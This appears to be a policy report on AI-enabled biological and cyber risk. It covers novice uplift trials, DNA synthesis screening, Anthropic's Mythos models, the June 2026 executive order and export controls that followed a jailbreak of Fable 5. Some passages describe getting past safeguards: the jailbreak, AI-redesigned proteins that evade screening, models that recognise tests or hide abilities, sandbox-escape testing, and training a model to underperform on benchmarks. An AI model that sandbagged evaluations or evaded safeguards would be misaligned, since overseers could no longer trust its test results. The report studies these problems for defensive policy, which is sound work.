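Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the groups did not differ meaningfully. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though chance could explain that gap (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and unlikely to be due to chance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, and a higher share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

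The researchers then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be an obstacle for any real attacker.

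AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favored the novices. More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them.

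Little of this advantage carried over to the laboratory, partly because laboratory work takes manual skill. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show what to do with one's hands. Novices also struggle to notice when an answer is wrong, and an analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND found that the models often gave them incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. These errors are a reason to treat the trial's result as temporary. Better models won't give novices manual skill, but they should make fewer mistakes, and companies have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025.

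People with training may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and spot errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test in which 33 biologists with doctorates planned work related to a biological catastrophe. They scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This test was also done on paper, and nobody appears to have published a trial like Active Site's with trained biologists, who are the most likely to succeed.

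### Safeguards as a precaution

The companies had to act before most of this evidence existed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block answers about biological weapons. It had not established that the model would help a novice, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision, after the model gave notable help with planning how to acquire a weapon. They also note that earlier studies of this type had as few as eight to ten participants.

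Acting on weak evidence made sense here because an attack would be irreversible and a company can relax its safeguards later. The burden falls on biologists whose legitimate questions a classifier flags as suspicious. It is less clear how well the safeguards worked. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dual-use potential, but only 11% of them used Opus 4, so the figure mainly reflects models with weaker protection.

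Companies still largely make these decisions themselves. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor California's law sets a test that a model must pass. The June 2026 executive order won't change this, because its classified threshold measures only cyber capability and would not cover a model that was unusually helpful with pathogens but unremarkable at hacking.

### What biological models can design

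In March 2025 the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The report concluded that AI tools could design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but that no existing tool could design a new virus from scratch, partly because scientists lacked the data to train such a tool. It also stressed that someone still has to build and test any design in a laboratory. It recommended watching for new datasets and capabilities that would change its conclusions.

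One such change came within six months, when King and colleagues (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025) used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They had about 300 of the designs made, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses pose no danger to people and might help treat infections that resist antibiotics. Their genomes are very small, and the researchers started from a well-studied natural example. The result does not show that anyone could design a virus that infects humans this way, but it makes the committee's conclusion about whole viruses look dated.

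### Screening DNA orders

Someone who designs a DNA sequence on a computer normally has to buy the DNA or print it on a laboratory machine. Screening adds a check at this step. The supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. The check is the same whether the design came from a chatbot, a biological model or a textbook.

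The US government first published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's AI order led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Trump's May 2025 order called for a replacement within 90 days, but it took 18 months. During that time, much of the screening in the United States was voluntary.

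The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its contents. Federally funded scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that print them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that NIST has verified
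- verify their customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New DNA printers must block any job that the screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test the screening systems by trying to fool them, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports reactions from three scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that somebody could use several suppliers to buy pieces that are too short to be checked. Gronvall noted that the policy doesn't cover DNA printers already in laboratories, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA.

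A bigger weakness is that the policy applies only to people with federal funding. A private company or a lone attacker can still buy from an uncertified supplier, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A funding condition is a reasonable way to govern university scientists, who depend on grants, but it can't deter a terrorist who doesn't receive federal funding.

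Congress could extend the duty to screen to all DNA suppliers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a narrower bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA companies (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies give up little by supporting a rule whose costs fall on another industry. The DNA companies' support is more telling, since suppliers that screen carefully now compete with ones that avoid the expense. Both bills will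 lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

Even a national law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders would leave out foreign suppliers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and warns that customers could send their orders to whichever country has the weakest rules. Hopkins (2026), however, suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell to Americans, many might screen all their orders, even without a treaty. This would not affect suppliers that don't want American customers, which are the ones an attacker would look for.

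### When AI disguises a sequence

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so an AI model that redesigns a dangerous protein into an unfamiliar form could defeat it. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used freely available AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers on improvements. The updated programs caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

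The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would be harmful. Even a harmful protein would be far from a complete virus. The study supports screening because it shows that suppliers can update their software as design tools improve. It also shows that a fixed list of sequences won't be enough and that NIST's tests will need to include AI-designed sequences.

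The data that would let other scientists check the team's work might also help someone evade screening. The team therefore gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, which reviews who is asking and why before releasing anything, with stricter conditions for more sensitive material. Other researchers can still repeat the study, which they could not do if the team had withheld the data.

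### Limits on training data and access to models

The same idea could apply to the data that biological models learn from. Governments could leave most biological data open, since it is harmless, and ask scientists to apply for access to the small part that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. This would work best for new experimental results, which the laboratory still controls. Pathogen genomes that have been in public databases for years cannot be recalled. Virologists also have reason to object, because they share data fastest during an outbreak, when waiting for a committee to approve access would do the most damage.

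Developers can instead leave hazardous data out of training. The makers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model performs poorly on them. That reduces the risk, but also makes the model less useful for developing vaccines. The protection is also fairly weak, because Evo 2 is an open-weight model that others can retrain. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that retraining a version of it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. Its ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity was still only a little better than chance. An expert attacker and a vaccine researcher would therefore both need some time and skill to restore what the exclusion removed.

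Managed access would avoid that trade-off. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can give vetted virologists a full version of a model and everyone else a restricted one. The big chatbot companies already do something similar for security researchers, so this would be a small step for them. But biological models often come from universities and small institutes that publish their weights and rarely have the money to host a model for years and vet applicants from many countries. Scientists at less famous institutions could also find it harder to get approval.

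Screening DNA orders deserves priority over limits on data or models because it puts most of the burden on a few suppliers, doesn't restrict computational research, and works even when a model's weights are already public. Tiered access is worth adding for new data that is plainly dangerous, since few scientists would lose access they have now. Asking every university to restrict access to its biological models would be much harder to justify while an American with no federal grant can still legally buy DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

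## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 executive order

Hacking has no equivalent to the screening of DNA orders, so a government that wants to limit AI-assisted hacking has to consider who can use the model. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Eight weeks later, President Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting rules, signed an order inviting companies to show such models to the government early.

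### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have since fixed both.

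The model had crossed no limit in American law, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's own safety policy didn't require it to withhold the model either. Anthropic judged that defenders should have it first. Eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Project Glasswing at its launch, and more than 40 others also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, to avoid hindering defensive work.

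On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to ration access, but Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need tools this good. In October it began moving the partners into a larger programme that has three tiers of access and that security teams can apply to join. The programme includes Mythos 5.1, a later model that Anthropic found substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

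### How good the model was

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent. There is much better evidence that Mythos Preview was a big advance in building exploits than in finding flaws.

In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 kinds of crash from an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn one into a working exploit, with five attempts from each starting point. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, had built two exploits in several hundred attempts at similar work, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those flaws. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone would not have taken over anyone's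 machine.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) soon followed with results on a harder test, ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws that developers have already fixed. With two hours for each flaw and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran these trials itself, though university researchers led the work on the benchmark.

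Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any of those puzzles before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The Chinese model Kimi K3 later completed the same attack once in ten attempts.

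Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were probably also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, received five reports from the model, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms.

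If Epoch AI is right, withholding the model hurt other defenders less than Anthropic's announcement suggests, because older models could already find many of the same flaws. Attackers, who need exploits, would have gained more from a release. Exploits also help defenders, because a working one proves that a reported flaw is real and spares them from investigating false alarms.

### The government testers

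Two government bodies do most of the testing that companies don't do themselves. The US body is CAISI, which the Commerce Secretary has made the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, joint research and advice on good practice. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

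In Britain, AISI evaluates the risks of advanced AI. It has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, so it can compare new models with older ones, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes. AISI uses its results to help governments prepare, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses on protecting themselves. Neither CAISI nor AISI can make a company submit a model or stop it from releasing one.

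### What their tests can show

Good testing requires the right version of the model. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers learn little about the skill of a model that refuses to attack anything. AISI's first copy of Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, an attack on a network with industrial equipment. AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in three of ten attempts, and completed the corporate attack in six of ten, up from three. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the improvement on the corporate attack. Anthropic had not launched a new product between the two tests, so a government that tests a model only once may soon have an outdated result.

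Results also depend on how much work the model is allowed to do and which tools it has. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview managed to run its own code with 21 of 41 flaws. Only one other model managed this, with two flaws, and it needed special software that its developer had not published. A success therefore proves that a model has an ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more tokens or different tools.

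Tests can also be too easy. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens for its shorter tasks, partly so that it can compare models over time. Even so, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks on every attempt. None would take a human expert more than 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how long a task the model could handle.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then behave better than usual or hide an ability. According to the system card, as quoted by the online reference site jc-aiwiki, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of Mythos Preview and found that it considered the possibility of being tested in about 29% of transcripts. That figure comes from tests of the model's behaviour, not its hacking, so it is not evidence that the model held back in AISI's simulations. Still, the possibility that a model recognises a test is another reason not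 to treat a low score as proof that it is safe.

The differences between simulations and real attacks mostly make models look more dangerous than they are. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with a foothold inside the network, which a real attacker has to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. In another outside test, described in Anthropic's system card, an early version of the model failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

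The flaws in OpenBSD and other widely used programs are better evidence than any simulation, because the software was real and its developers confirmed the flaws by fixing them. But the flaws don't show that the model could carry out a whole attack against people trying to stop it.

### The 90-day draft

The White House was drafting its own response by May. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the draft to concern that powerful models such as Mythos could threaten national security and the economy. Under the draft, the government would have asked companies to let security agencies examine their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026).

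Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House adviser David Sacks among those who had objected. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable changes in which the maximum preview fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary gained a consulting role. The clause against mandatory licensing, which Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) treats as a third change, was at most a clearer statement of the same policy. Frazier and Rozenshtein had noted a week before the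 signing that the draft already disclaimed any mandatory authority.

### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security share the work. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no public definition of that term, no compute figure and no list of dangerous abilities. Officials will share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

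The director of the NSA makes the final decision and must consult the White House and other agencies. On a literal reading, the director decides only where the threshold lies, but most commentators interpret the sentence as also letting the director decide which models cross it.

The same departments must design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government would choose those partners together, and the partners would get early access to protect critical infrastructure. The government's access would be subject to conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but the order doesn't specify what officials should do with the model during the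 30 days.

The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although many press reports mistakenly described it as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public might wait months or never get it.

The order's preview could also delay the defenders it is supposed to help. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its own staff on 24 February. By 7 April, six weeks later, many partners had been using the model for several weeks. A full 30-day preview would have delayed some of those partners unless it had begun before most of Anthropic's staff had the model. The order allows a shorter preview, which would often be wise for a model like this one.

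The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave up little by including this clause, because the order invokes no statute that would support such a requirement. Just Security's analysis argues that the courts would have quickly blocked one that Congress had not authorised.

Other parts of the order may do more for ordinary computer users. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Homeland Security must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. The Service also warns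 that collecting sensitive details about models and flaws in federal systems would give foreign hackers a new target.

### The companion memorandum

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to give staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

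The memorandum also gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing developers to protect their models from theft and distillation. The help could include threat intelligence, joint attempts to break a model's safeguards, employee vetting and better data centre security.

Under the two documents, the NSA helps set the test for covered models, may help guard the companies' secrets, and is one of the agencies supposed to adopt the models quickly. The memorandum requires rigorous testing of the systems agencies adopt and bars using those systems for unlawful surveillance. But a company that depends on the NSA for security help and hopes to sell to the government may find it hard to decline a "voluntary" preview.

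### Should the threshold be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Tech Policy Press explains that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A public test would show a hostile government which abilities American officials worry about most, and it would let a developer avoid the label by training its model to do badly on the tested tasks while leaving the underlying skill mostly intact.

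The government can still disclose what kinds of ability it is looking for, just as an exam board publishes its syllabus but keeps its questions secret. ExploitBench already publishes a ladder of 16 steps, from triggering a flaw to taking full control of the program, so a foreign intelligence service would learn little from a general statement that full control is one of those abilities. Another Tech Policy Press article argues that the categories of ability, the standard of evidence and the decision process should all be unclassified.

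It also says developers should be able to predict, before training ends, whether a model will be covered. No threshold based on ability can meet that requirement, because nobody can fully predict what a model will be able to do. Under the order, a company can at least ask the government whether a model will be covered while still developing it.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objects that companies can decline the preview but not the label. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". In practice, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without the developer's help, and the label alone creates no duties under the order. The label could still matter if other officials used it to justify action under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the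 Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the classified testing process could not have been running by then.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. AISI's results show how easily it could make one. If the threshold were completing the corporate attack in at least half of ten attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview, with three successes, would have fallen below it, and the newer version, with six, would have crossed it. A larger token budget or better tools might have changed the first result. The choice of threshold, token budget and tools determines which models are covered, and under the order people outside the government may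 never be able to check it.

Just Security's June article is more optimistic, because whether a model exploits a flaw is a fairly objective question. It therefore argues that the government should make the review mandatory, since a voluntary one can't bind a reckless developer. It is right about reckless developers, but knowing that a model exploits one flaw doesn't tell officials how many flaws it should have to exploit, and with how much help, to count as "covered". A mandatory review would make it more important to set that threshold correctly and to let companies challenge it.

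Other critics think the test is too narrow. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects the views of experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They broadly support the order, but they want the government to consider biological and other dangers as well as hacking, and to include models that companies use internally and never plan to release. They also want it to let qualified outsiders test models and to agree in advance how companies will respond to the findings. The order has no procedure for cases where the NSA and a developer disagree about how dangerous a model is.

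### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that would leave the final decision with the government. The Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience with the agencies involved, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service before officials authorise it.

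The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because the Defense Department already pays for much of their work. They could still catch a badly chosen token budget or an outdated test without making the questions public. But their work would take time, so the government would have to involve them while designing the benchmark instead of adding another review to the 30 days.

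The order has no criteria for trusted partners, so the second change is for NIST to publish some, based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A regional water company could then see whether it qualified and what it lacked, and could more easily complain if a better-connected rival got access first. The government has little reason to keep these criteria secret, since an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that water companies are eligible. Publishing them should come first, because it is inexpensive and doesn't depend on settling the argument over the classified benchmark.

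## Export controls and a supply-chain designation used against Anthropic

The June 2026 order relies on companies agreeing to take part. Ten days after President Trump signed it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to force Anthropic to restrict two models. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a security risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic has challenged that label in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

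### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US dual-use export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. Companies would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same figure as in Biden's 2023 executive order. The rule exempted open-weight models.

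The rule had the usual weakness of a compute threshold, but it was public and applied to every developer. It also controlled the movement of a file, which a company can track. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the rule covered weights and not the models themselves. A customer in Paris could still have sent prompts to a model running on a server in Virginia.

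On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). That left the control list without an entry for model weights. When officials wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had no general rule to apply and wrote to one company instead.

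### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that block requests for dangerous hacking work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and a person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

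The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak. An administration official said the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and wrote the letter when that failed (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).

Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary,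 according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Two days later more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June Lutnick partly eased the restriction, letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American institutions, among them government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's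 Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His letter, quoted by The Indian Express (2026), records what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
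- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about any malicious activity

Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. The restriction on two models thus led to commitments about future models. After the restriction ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have access to Mythos 5.

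### Two accounts of the flaw

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, giving the administration's side. Sacks said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, so the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

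Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that someone had asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic's later account acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But when Anthropic repeated the exercise with eight other models, all of them wrote the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

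If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk, because a Chinese intelligence officer could have done the same work with a Chinese model. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but the claim is easy to check. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings agreed that the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

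The government has not published its own technical case. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with a recall unless officials had evidence they have not released.

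Officials may have had a second worry. Semafor reported they were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern fits a letter about foreign military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does, but it would justify cutting off only those partners, not all foreigners.

Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. It is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon jailbreak would score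 low on the first two, though perhaps high on ease of use. An agreed scale would have let the two sides debate the jailbreak's severity in more precise terms than "cyber weapon" and "minor".

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the next paragraph of the statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't require one. That may be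 true of such letters in general, but it doesn't settle whether this statute requires a review.

The second authority, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for a requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country. Is-informed letters have usually restricted sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce could defend the broader scope by arguing that a Russian officer can open an account from Canada, but that officer could also pose as an American, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

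Both authorities apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein identifies three possible exports: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case of technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users.

Some of the models' answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack tool could qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not identify a controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Most of the answers also did not exist yet.

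The government's case is weakest on access. The regulations treat access by a foreign national inside the United States as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not one either. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, treat remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone using Fable 5 sends text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the design or the source code.

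The Commerce Department's best reply is that distillation lets a rival copy much of a model's ability with only remote access. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories were distilling its models.

The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source from object code. The regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to make something a release.

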